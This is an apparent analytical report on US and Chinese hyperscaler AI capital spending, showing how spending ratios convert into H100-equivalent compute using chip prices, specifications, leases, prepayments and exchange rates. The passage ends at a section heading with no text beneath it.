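# Comparing Chinese and US hyperscaler AI spending in dollars and in delivered compute

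## What AI capital spending buys and how compute is counted

A handful of American and Chinese companies own most of the world's largest data centres. Chinese spending on AI infrastructure is usually estimated at about a tenth of the US level, though estimates for 2026 that include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are nearer a fifth or a sixth. The ratio of computing power can be higher or lower than the ratio of spending, because the two groups buy different chips at different prices, pay different amounts for buildings and electricity, and get different amounts of useful work out of their machines.

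A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs very large data centres. The US group consists of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and the Chinese group consists of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65% of the world's cloud-computing market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips, describes three uses for the US companies' AI chips: renting computing power to customers, training and running the owner's own models, and powering products such as search and advertising. The mix differs by company. Meta has no cloud business, while Oracle's AI chips mainly serve cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the leading models, rent most of their capacity from the hyperscalers, so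 a comparison of hyperscalers is only loosely a comparison of AI laboratories.

### What capital expenditure covers

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets. For an AI data centre, these include the AI chips, the rest of the servers, networking equipment, land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. Capex excludes running costs such as electricity, staff and maintenance. A tenant's capex also excludes most rented capacity, because the data centre's owner records the capex and the tenant records a running cost.

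Carpinelli and colleagues price a modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling. The server rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year, but renting an equivalent rack from a large cloud provider costs between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. A tenant could therefore pay more in a year than the owner paid to build, and ordinarily none of that rent would appear in the tenant's capex.

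Company totals are much harder to interpret than the cost of one rack, because the hyperscalers do not report AI spending separately. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia equipment reached about 30% of capex at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. That is well below the two-thirds for a rack, but a rack is a finished AI installation, while a company's total also includes ordinary servers and buildings that do not have chips yet. Amazon's total includes a lot of retail infrastructure, such as warehouses. Oracle leases its data centres, so the vast majority of its capex goes on computing equipment. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more AI hardware than a dollar of Amazon's, and comparisons between countries have the same problem.

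### What an AI chip does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Its thousands of small cores work in parallel, so it does this far faster than a conventional processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google also designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. In China the leading maker is Huawei, with its Ascend line, and Alibaba and Baidu also have chip businesses.

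The chip specifications that matter most here are rated speed and memory bandwidth. Rated speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data between its memory and its computing cores. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format that AI models tolerate well) and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second.

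Whether a chip's rated speed or its memory bandwidth matters more depends on the job. In training, chips process huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, spread over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so rated speed and networking matter a lot. Inference runs the finished model for users. A chatbot writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each piece, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Operators can ease this limit by serving many users with each reading of the weights, which makes rated speed matter more.

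### Why the two sides buy different chips

US export controls are the main reason. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. BIS restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has far less processing power (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip. Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the tightest limit on Huawei's production. The US government halted H20 sales in spring 2025 and approved them again that summer, but Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that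 Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200, and a rule of 15 January 2026 opened such sales to case-by-case review (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, that August, but the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. Chinese hyperscalers are left with older or weakened Nvidia chips, a few H200s, domestic chips, and computing power rented abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 now also restricts.

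### The H100-equivalent

Adding up the compute of different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's rated 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

The H20, for example, has a rated 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations a second, about 15% of the H100's 1,979 trillion (296 / 1,979 = 0.1496). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese users, estimates that Chinese buyers obtained 1,495,352 H20s. Multiplying by 0.1496 gives a little under 224,000 H100e, in line with ChinaTalk's own figure of 223,658.

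This division is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958, but an asterisk marks that figure as assuming sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. It is twice the ordinary, or "dense", speed. Dividing the H20's dense 296 by 3,958 therefore puts the chip at 7.5% of an H100. Mixing number formats produces the same error. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 148 for the H20 in 16-bit arithmetic, and dividing that by the H100's dense 8-bit speed also gives 7.5%.

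Even a correct conversion leaves out a lot. The table compares the two chips with the H200, whose figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Speed relative to H100 (H100e) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
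| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |

Counting chips in H100e leaves out differences in memory, networking and software. The H100 and H200 have the same processor but different memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and each counts as one H100e. An H800 also counts as a full H100 despite its slower links. ChinaTalk counts each Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100e, but warns that outsiders have not established how well Chinese chips live up to their specifications.

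Because H100e leaves out memory, it can greatly understate how well the H20 runs language models. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), writing shortly before Nvidia began mass production of its new China range, calculated that one of the chips would beat the H100 by more than 20% at this task. The Institute for Progress gives about the same figure for the H20 by name. That is close to the chip's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth, which suggests that the result holds where reading memory is the bottleneck. Where arithmetic is the bottleneck, the H100 is 6.68 times faster, according to the reading of Nvidia's specifications in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). One H20 may therefore do the work of 0.15 H100s or of 1.2, depending on the job. This gap fits ChinaTalk's view that H100e is a better guide to training strength than to inference.

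### From dollars to delivered compute

With a unit in hand, a budget converts into computing capacity as follows:

**delivered compute = spending × share spent on AI chips ÷ price per chip × rated speed per chip × utilisation**

Multiplying capital spending by the share that goes to chips gives the chip budget. Dividing that budget by the price per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by each chip's speed in H100 equivalents (H100e) gives rated compute. Delivered compute is rated compute times utilisation, the fraction of rated capacity that real work achieves after idle time and delays from memory, networking and software. One H100e of delivered compute is therefore the output of an H100 running constantly at its full rated speed, which no H100 achieves in practice.

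Suppose a company spends $4.5 billion on a thousand of the racks that Carpinelli and colleagues describe. Two-thirds, or $3 billion, goes on server racks holding 72,000 chips, or about $41,700 a chip. At roughly 2.5 H100e for each chip of this generation, the company has bought 180,000 H100e of rated compute. If utilisation were 35% (a number chosen only for the example), it would have 63,000 H100e of delivered compute.

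The share of spending and the price per chip have to cover the same equipment. Here the two-thirds share covers whole server racks, including conventional processors, and the $41,700 price is one chip's portion of a rack's cost. Dividing that spending by the price of a bare chip would overstate how many chips the company bought.

To compare the two countries, divide the US version of the formula by the Chinese one:

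**compute ratio = spending ratio × (US chip share ÷ Chinese chip share) × (Chinese price ÷ US price) × (US speed ÷ Chinese speed) × (US utilisation ÷ Chinese utilisation)**

The spending ratio is US hyperscaler capex divided by Chinese hyperscaler capex over the same period. Each bracketed term corrects this ratio, widening the gap if it is above 1 and narrowing it if it is below 1. The price term is inverted relative to the others because the same money buys fewer chips at a higher price.

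Converting spending into compute requires correcting for both chip price and chip speed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had about a third of the H100's computing performance and cost about a third as much, so a dollar spent on either chip bought about the same amount of compute. For these two chips, correcting only for price would cut the estimated ratio of US to Chinese compute by two-thirds, and correcting only for speed would triple it.

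Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so the calculation needs an average. Epoch AI divides the total rated performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by their total price, which weights each model by the money spent on it. A simple average across models would give a chip that hardly anyone bought as much weight as the most common one.

Errors in the corrections compound because the corrections are multiplied together. If all four were 20% too high, the compute ratio would be slightly more than twice its true value, even if the spending figures were accurate to the nearest billion dollars.

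### Compute added in a year and compute held at a date

The formula converts a year's spending into the compute that spending adds, which is a flow. The compute a company has on a given day is a stock, built up over several years. The two can give different US-to-China ratios. Suppose US companies add 10 units of compute one year and 30 the next, while Chinese companies add 2 and then 3. The flow ratio in the second year is 10 to 1. The stock ratio at the end of that year is 40 to 5, or 8 to 1, because it includes the first year, when US companies added only 5 times as much.

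Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100 equivalents in 2025 as in 2024, so roughly three-quarters of the two-year total came in 2025. When purchases grow this fast, recent ones make up most of a buyer's stock of compute, but older ones make up a larger share if the buyer's access to new chips has narrowed. The H20s that Chinese companies bought before the 2025 halt count toward their stock at the end of 2026 but not toward that year's flow.

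Timing makes both measures less precise. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the finished machines may take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start work. For CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. Spending on land and buildings may come even earlier, so part of one year's capex supports chips that arrive the next year. Chip failures also reduce the working stock, but ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips from its count.

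## Put the two spending totals on the same basis

Any error in the spending ratio carries straight through to the compute ratio. Published US-to-Chinese spending ratios range from about 5 to 1 to more than 10 to 1, mostly depending on whether they include ByteDance, an unlisted company whose budget is publicly known only through press reports. The four largest US hyperscalers are spending roughly ten times as much in 2026 as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined. Adding ByteDance at its highest reported budget lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1.

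### The US total

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the four companies' accounts. The table compares each company's spending that quarter with its guidance, or forecast, for the calendar year. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

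| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so to meet their guidance they need to spend roughly $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, close to what they spent in the third.

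*Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers*, published by the credit-rating agency Moody's in August 2026, projected more than $785 billion in 2026 capex for six US companies: the big four and two others, which the investment platform Webull names as Oracle and CoreWeave. Those two add only about 8% to the midpoint of the four companies' guidance. KBRA's *AI Credit* shows similar concentration in a group of seven US companies that includes Nvidia, Broadcom and Oracle, with the big four accounting for around 89% of capex. The choice of US companies therefore matters much less than the choice of Chinese ones.

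### The Chinese total

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish quarterly capex in yuan.

| Company | April to June 2026 (billion yuan) | July to September 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Alibaba | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Baidu | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Total | 131.9 | 139.2 |

Tencent's figures come from its stock-exchange filing, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Alibaba's September-quarter figures come from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), which relays the company's results, and Baidu's come from 凤凰网's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026). Caixin Global gives the June-quarter figures for Alibaba and Baidu.

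The total barely changed between the two quarters, even though Tencent's capex rose by more than half and Alibaba's fell by a quarter. Alibaba attributed changes in its capex between periods partly to swings in its purchasing cycle, so a Chinese company's capex in a single quarter is weak evidence of its annual budget.

ByteDance's total is harder to establish. In early May, Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that the company had raised its budget, and TechNode's *ByteDance boosts AI infrastructure spending by 25% to $28 billion this year* (2026) put the new total at 200 billion yuan, up from 160 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing a budget more than double its 2025 spending. All three reports rely on unnamed people familiar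 with the plans.

In November, 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) still described a plan of up to $70 billion as central to ByteDance's AI strategy, but did not tie it to a particular year. That figure is a ceiling, and some coverage kept using the lower number. NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*, from late August, gave the 2026 plan as 200 billion yuan. A careful comparison should include both figures.

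Moody's puts the 2025 capex of the leading Chinese technology firms at about $65 billion and forecasts $140–165 billion for each of the next two years, according to Caixin Global. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports the forecast as about $140 billion for 2026 and $165 billion for 2027.

### The third quarter, without ByteDance

Alibaba reports its 50.477 billion yuan as $7.529 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about 6.70 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the three listed companies' 139.2 billion yuan is $20.8 billion.

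**$210.2 billion ÷ $20.8 billion = 10.1**

The same calculation for the second quarter gives about 8.8 to 1. The gap was much wider a year earlier. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the four US companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when Alibaba and Tencent together spent 44.5 billion yuan, or roughly $6.2 billion at the exchange rate then. The ratio was therefore about 18 to 1, compared with 10.7 to 1 for the same six companies in 2026. Tencent accounts for most of the change, because its capex was only 13 billion yuan in the 2025 quarter.

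### The full year, with ByteDance

An annual ratio needs some estimation, because the companies have not yet reported their fourth quarters. One way to fill the gaps is as follows:

- **Tencent** spent 166.2 billion yuan in nine months. A fourth quarter at the average of the previous two (67.1 billion) brings the year to 233.3 billion.
- **Alibaba** spent roughly 126 billion yuan in its fiscal year to March 2026, according to NextFin News, or 31.5 billion a quarter. Using that average for January to March, the reported figures for the next two quarters and their average for the fourth gives 208.8 billion.
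- **Baidu**, at the average of its last two reported quarters, would spend 37.4 billion.

Together that makes 479.5 billion yuan, or $71.5 billion. ByteDance's $70 billion would almost double it, to $141.5 billion. Against the midpoint of US guidance, the ratio is:

**$730 billion ÷ $141.5 billion = 5.2**

If ByteDance spends only 200 billion yuan, the Chinese total falls to about $101 billion and the ratio rises to 7.2. Excluding ByteDance, the ratio is 10.2, almost the same as in the third quarter.

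Moody's puts US spending at $785 billion and Chinese spending at $140 billion, a ratio of 5.6 to 1, which it rounds to six. Its Chinese total is within 2% of the company-by-company estimate that uses the higher ByteDance figure, $70 billion. The three listed companies could hardly reach $140 billion by themselves, so Moody's almost certainly counts ByteDance at close to that figure. Both totals therefore probably depend on the same press reports, which makes their agreement weaker support than it looks.

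### Where "a tenth" came from

The figure predates the 2026 spending surge. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, features an article by the Jinduan Research Institute. Jinduan compared Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com, Kuaishou, Meituan and NetEase. It found that the Chinese companies' capex fell from a sixth of the US companies' in 2020 to a tenth by 2024.

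Jinduan also gave totals for five years, which produce a different ratio:

**5.36 trillion yuan ÷ 0.63 trillion yuan = 8.5**

"A tenth" was the figure for 2024 alone, and the cumulative gap was somewhat smaller because earlier years had lower ratios. The cumulative ratio of 8.5 is more relevant to the stock of equipment the companies have built up, although much of what they bought in 2020 had little to do with AI.

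The list of companies is odd. It includes the short-video company Kuaishou but not the much larger ByteDance, an omission that puzzled Ding and several of the article's Chinese readers. It also includes JD.com, a retailer, and Meituan, a delivery company. Ding cautioned that articles of this kind often give no sources, and he could not confirm some of Jinduan's other statistics.

In 2026, a tenth is still about right for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, but it is too low for Chinese hyperscalers as a group. Including ByteDance, even at the lower of its two reported budgets, raises the Chinese share to about a seventh.

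The figure of one fifth also has more than one origin. *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a 2025 Reuters column, cited a Bank of America estimate that AI capex in all of China might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year. The column called this a fifth of the annual US spending that the consultancy Bain expected over the rest of the decade. That comparison sets one year of spending across all of China against an average of future US spending, so its resemblance to the 2026 ratio for hyperscalers is largely a coincidence.

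### How much each choice matters

The next table starts from the third-quarter ratio of 10.1 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|
| None (four US firms, three listed Chinese firms) | 10.1 |
| Add a quarter of ByteDance's $70 billion | 5.5 |
| Add a quarter of ByteDance's 200 billion yuan | 7.4 |
| Use Tencent's cash payments instead of capex booked | 11.5 |
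| Add Tencent's prepayments for compute | 6.3 |
| Count only Amazon's cloud division, AWS | 8.8 |
| Convert at 7.14 yuan to the dollar instead of 6.70 | 10.8 |

Only Tencent's prepayments come close to ByteDance in their effect, and they are also the hardest item to interpret.

### Tencent's two capex figures

Tencent's capex for the third quarter was either 81.4 billion or 65.1 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) gives both: the larger number is capex, and the smaller is capex payments. A company normally books a server as an asset when it takes delivery, but it may pay the supplier earlier or later. In the second quarter the order was reversed, with 52.8 billion yuan booked and about 59.3 billion paid. Over the two quarters Tencent booked 134.2 billion and paid 124.4 billion, a difference of only 8%. (Some coverage has a third figure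 for the September quarter, 63.6 billion, for payments on what Tencent calls operating capex.)

Booked capex is the better starting point for estimating compute because it is closer to the equipment that has arrived. Using the same basis for both countries matters most, though. If the US figure included equipment not yet paid for and the Chinese figure counted only cash payments, the comparison would overstate the gap.

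Neither Tencent figure includes its prepayments for computing power. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Without the prepayments it would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan, so they came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capex. NextFin News reports another 51.4 billion yuan of prepayments in the second quarter. That brings the total for the two quarters to about 137 billion yuan, or $20 billion.

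Tencent records this money under operating cash flow, with running costs rather than equipment purchases. That suggests much of it pays for the use of other companies' machines under long-term contracts, although Tencent has not published a breakdown. Adding the third-quarter prepayments to capex would lower the ratio to 6.3, but it would count payments for capacity that may arrive over several years as a single quarter's spending. It would also lead to double counting if some of the money is for equipment that Tencent later books as its own. The US companies have future commitments too, including $924 billion in purchase commitments at Google alone at the end of September. Prepayments are best left out of the headline ratio and reported beside it, as a sign that capex understates Tencent's spending on compute.

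### Leases

Much of the US build-out is also missing from capex, because developers build data centres and lease them to the hyperscalers. A finance lease resembles a purchase, so the tenant books the asset, and some companies include it in reported capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and stays out of capex. A lease that has not yet begun appears in neither capex nor the balance sheet.

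These differences can be large. Microsoft's capex for the June quarter was $31.9 billion according to Caixin Global, but Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates imply a little over $40 billion. Finance leases probably explain most of the gap. They would also explain why late delivery of capacity by third parties led Microsoft to cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion in October.

In February, Moody's (2026) counted $969 billion in future lease payments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). By August, Moody's total for six companies was about $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for leases that had not yet begun.

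Adding $1.2 trillion to one year's capex would be a mistake because it covers rent over the whole life of the leases, and some of it will show up in capex anyway when finance leases begin. If the leases yet to begin ran for an average of 15 years (an illustrative figure), they would cost about $55 billion a year, or 7% of the capex Moody's projects for 2026. So leases widen the annual gap, but by far less than $1.2 trillion.

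A company can get a data centre with little capex by renting it. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Tencent paid only 2 billion yuan on lease liabilities in the third quarter, and its prepayments for compute look like the nearest Chinese counterpart to the big US leases.

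### Spending that is not for AI

Amazon's retail infrastructure is the easiest item to remove. AWS, the company's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Replacing Amazon's total with the AWS figure lowers the four-company total to $182.6 billion and the ratio to 8.8. This adjustment is only partial, because AWS also buys plenty of ordinary servers and storage.

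The Chinese totals need the same treatment, but the companies disclose less detail. Tencent's definition of capex includes computer equipment, software, data centres, land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content. Alibaba has a large retail business, and it attributed part of its spending increase to conventional processors for AI agents. Removing warehouses from the US side alone would make the US-to-China ratio too low. Where the Chinese companies give no breakdown, it is safer to compare total capex on both sides and account for the AI share separately.

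### Location, and the companies left out

A company's capex includes spending on assets it owns anywhere in the world. When Alibaba builds a data centre in Brazil or France, as it planned to do in 2025, the cost counts as its capex. Machines it rents abroad normally don't count. US hyperscalers also build all over the world, so none of these totals measures spending inside China or the United States.

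A comparison of hyperscalers also leaves out Chinese telecom operators, state-backed computing centres and Huawei. Bank of America's estimate for the whole country in 2025 was $98 billion, about 50% more than the $65 billion that Moody's gives for the leading technology companies. The two estimates define spending differently, so the $33 billion difference is only a rough guide to what everyone else in China spent. The comparison leaves out US companies too, such as specialist cloud companies and AI laboratories that build for themselves. Adding China's state sector without adding these US companies would mean comparing a whole country with a few companies.

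### Exchange rates and fiscal years

The yuan strengthened between the 2025 estimates and the latest results. TechNode's conversion of 200 billion yuan to $28 billion implies a rate of about 7.14 yuan to the dollar, while Alibaba's latest results imply 6.70. At the newer rate, the same budget is worth nearly $30 billion. This changes the ratio by about 6%, which is small compared with the uncertainty over ByteDance, but converting every Chinese figure at the average rate for the period when the company spent the money easily avoids the problem.

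Mismatched fiscal years can cause larger errors. Alibaba's fiscal 2026 ended in March 2026, and its capex of 126 billion yuan for that year is only about 60% of the estimate above for calendar 2026. Matching that figure with US guidance for 2026 would compare mostly 2025 spending with 2026 spending, at a time when budgets were growing very quickly. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its first fiscal quarter is the third calendar quarter.

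### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

US spending is still accelerating. Moody's expects its six US companies to approach $1 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the big four alone could reach that total. Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" capex than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. $1 trillion would be about six times Moody's $165 billion figure for China, a slightly higher ratio than in 2026. The dollar gap would grow from about $645 billion to $835 billion.

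ByteDance could also change the ratio. In August, 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had internally discussed a $100 billion budget for 2027 if business conditions held up. If ByteDance spent that much and the other three kept spending at their third-quarter pace, the Chinese total would be about $183 billion and the ratio would be 5.5.

Paying for this spending is becoming harder in both countries. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, as did Tencent and Baidu. Moody's considers the US companies better placed to raise money because they have higher share valuations and can borrow from deeper bond markets. The Chinese companies are still raising large sums. Alibaba planned a share sale of HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) in August, and ByteDance received more than $30 billion in commitments for a loan it had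 set at $20 billion.

On their November earnings calls, Alibaba and Tencent both said they expected the surge to end. According to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), Alibaba's chief financial officer, Xu Hong, said its investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. He expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 if the supply of Alibaba's own chips grew on schedule. Tencent's management said its cash capex was already at its peak and would fluctuate around that level through 2027 before declining. Tencent's prepayments should shrink sooner because it has now signed the long-term contracts it wanted.

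If US budgets keep rising after 2027, these plans imply a wider spending ratio in 2028. The compute ratio might not widen as much. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to fall substantially that year. If they do, a smaller Chinese budget could still buy as many machines.

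## Convert chip budgets into rated compute

At the usual US price, $1 billion buys about 63,000 H100e of Nvidia's B300, one of the main chips US hyperscalers bought in 2026. The same money buys between 14,000 and 46,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips, depending on the model. A realistic mix of Ascends comes to about 31,000 H100e, so a dollar of US chip spending buys roughly twice as much rated compute as a dollar of Chinese chip spending.

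Each figure is $1 billion divided by the price per chip and multiplied by the chip's H100e. Most of the speeds are known from specification sheets. Prices are much less certain, because large buyers negotiate their own terms and Chinese prices rose quickly during 2026.

### Prices and specifications

Except for the 910C's, the speeds below are for dense 8-bit computation, the format on which the H100e is based. Yuan prices are converted at 6.71 to the dollar, the rate Reuters used in September.

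| Chip | Price per chip | Basis of price | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about $40,000 | Estimated | 5,000 | 8.0 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | No public price | about 17,500 | 22 | about 8.8 |
| Google TPUv7 | – | Mostly for own use | about 4,600 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | Mostly for own use | about 2,520 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
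| Nvidia H200 | $65,200 | Reported (Chinese tender) | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | $15,000–25,000 | Reported (weak source) | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | over $16,400 | Reported | 752 (16-bit) | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | over $11,900 | Reported | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | Assumed | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | over $37,300 | Reported | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.51 |

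The prices for the B300, H20 and 950DT need some care. Epoch AI puts the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the 950DT, noting that the Huawei chip has no authoritative price. The higher 950DT price and the other two Huawei prices come from a September Reuters report, whose unnamed sources gave each as a minimum. The H20 range is the least reliable entry in the table because it comes from a chart in a newsletter item, AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026).

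The H200 price comes from a tender. Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier in October for two cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. A hyperscaler ordering thousands would probably pay less.

Some of the speeds in the table are calculated from other figures. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the B300's 16-bit speed as 2,500 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H100. Both chips run twice as fast at 8 bits, so the B300 is 2.53 times as fast as the H100 at either precision. Epoch AI expects Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, to be about 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4 bits. That implies 35,000 trillion operations a second, which the table halves for 8-bit work. The TPU and Trainium speeds are Google's and Amazon's own ratings.

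Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 is missing because its price and speed are not well established. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that in August Alibaba began renting out large linked groups of M890s that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights). That figure describes a whole group of unknown size, so it cannot be converted into a speed per chip.

Huawei's newest chips, the 950PR and 950DT, each have about a third less rated compute than their predecessor, the 910C. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes this as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI has a compatible explanation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres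 each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

### The B300 against the 950DT

Epoch AI compares the two chips at 4-bit precision. It measures speed in PFLOPS, where one PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations a second.

**B300: 13.5 PFLOPS ÷ $40,000 = 0.34 trillion operations a second per dollar**

**950DT: 2 PFLOPS ÷ $20,000 = 0.10 trillion operations a second per dollar**

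The B300 is 6.75 times as fast and costs twice as much, so it delivers about 3.4 times as much speed per dollar.

Memory bandwidth gives a very different result. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT moves 4 at half the price, so both provide 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. For work limited by how fast a chip reads memory, such as generating a chatbot's answer, a Chinese buyer paying $20,000 for a 950DT gets as much for the money as an American buying B300s.

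### Why the number format changes the answer

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip process more of them each second. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The 950DT goes from 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits to 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits, while the B300 goes from 5 PFLOPS to 13.5. The B300 is therefore rated at 5 times the speed of the 950DT at 8 bits and 6.75 times at 4 bits.

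Repeating the comparison in H100e, which uses 8-bit speeds, gives a smaller gap:

**B300: $1 billion ÷ $40,000 × 2.53 = 63,200 H100e**

**950DT: $1 billion ÷ $20,000 × 0.505 = 25,300 H100e**

**63,200 ÷ 25,300 = 2.5**

Both 3.4 and 2.5 are valid. The 4-bit figure suits a company that runs finished models at very low precision, which works for many models. Training generally needs 8 or 16 bits, so the 4-bit figure would exaggerate the US advantage there. The 8-bit figure is better for a whole budget, which covers both training and running models. It also matches the H100e counts of installed chips, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode to use as a reference.

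The format matters even more for the 910C, which has no native 8-bit mode. Epoch AI gets the 0.76 in the table by dividing the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's, so the score is fair for 16-bit work. On a job written for 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 would run at 1,979 trillion operations a second, while the 910C would stay at its 16-bit speed of 752 trillion. The 910C would then count as 0.38 H100e, half its score in the table.

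### How much a 950DT really costs

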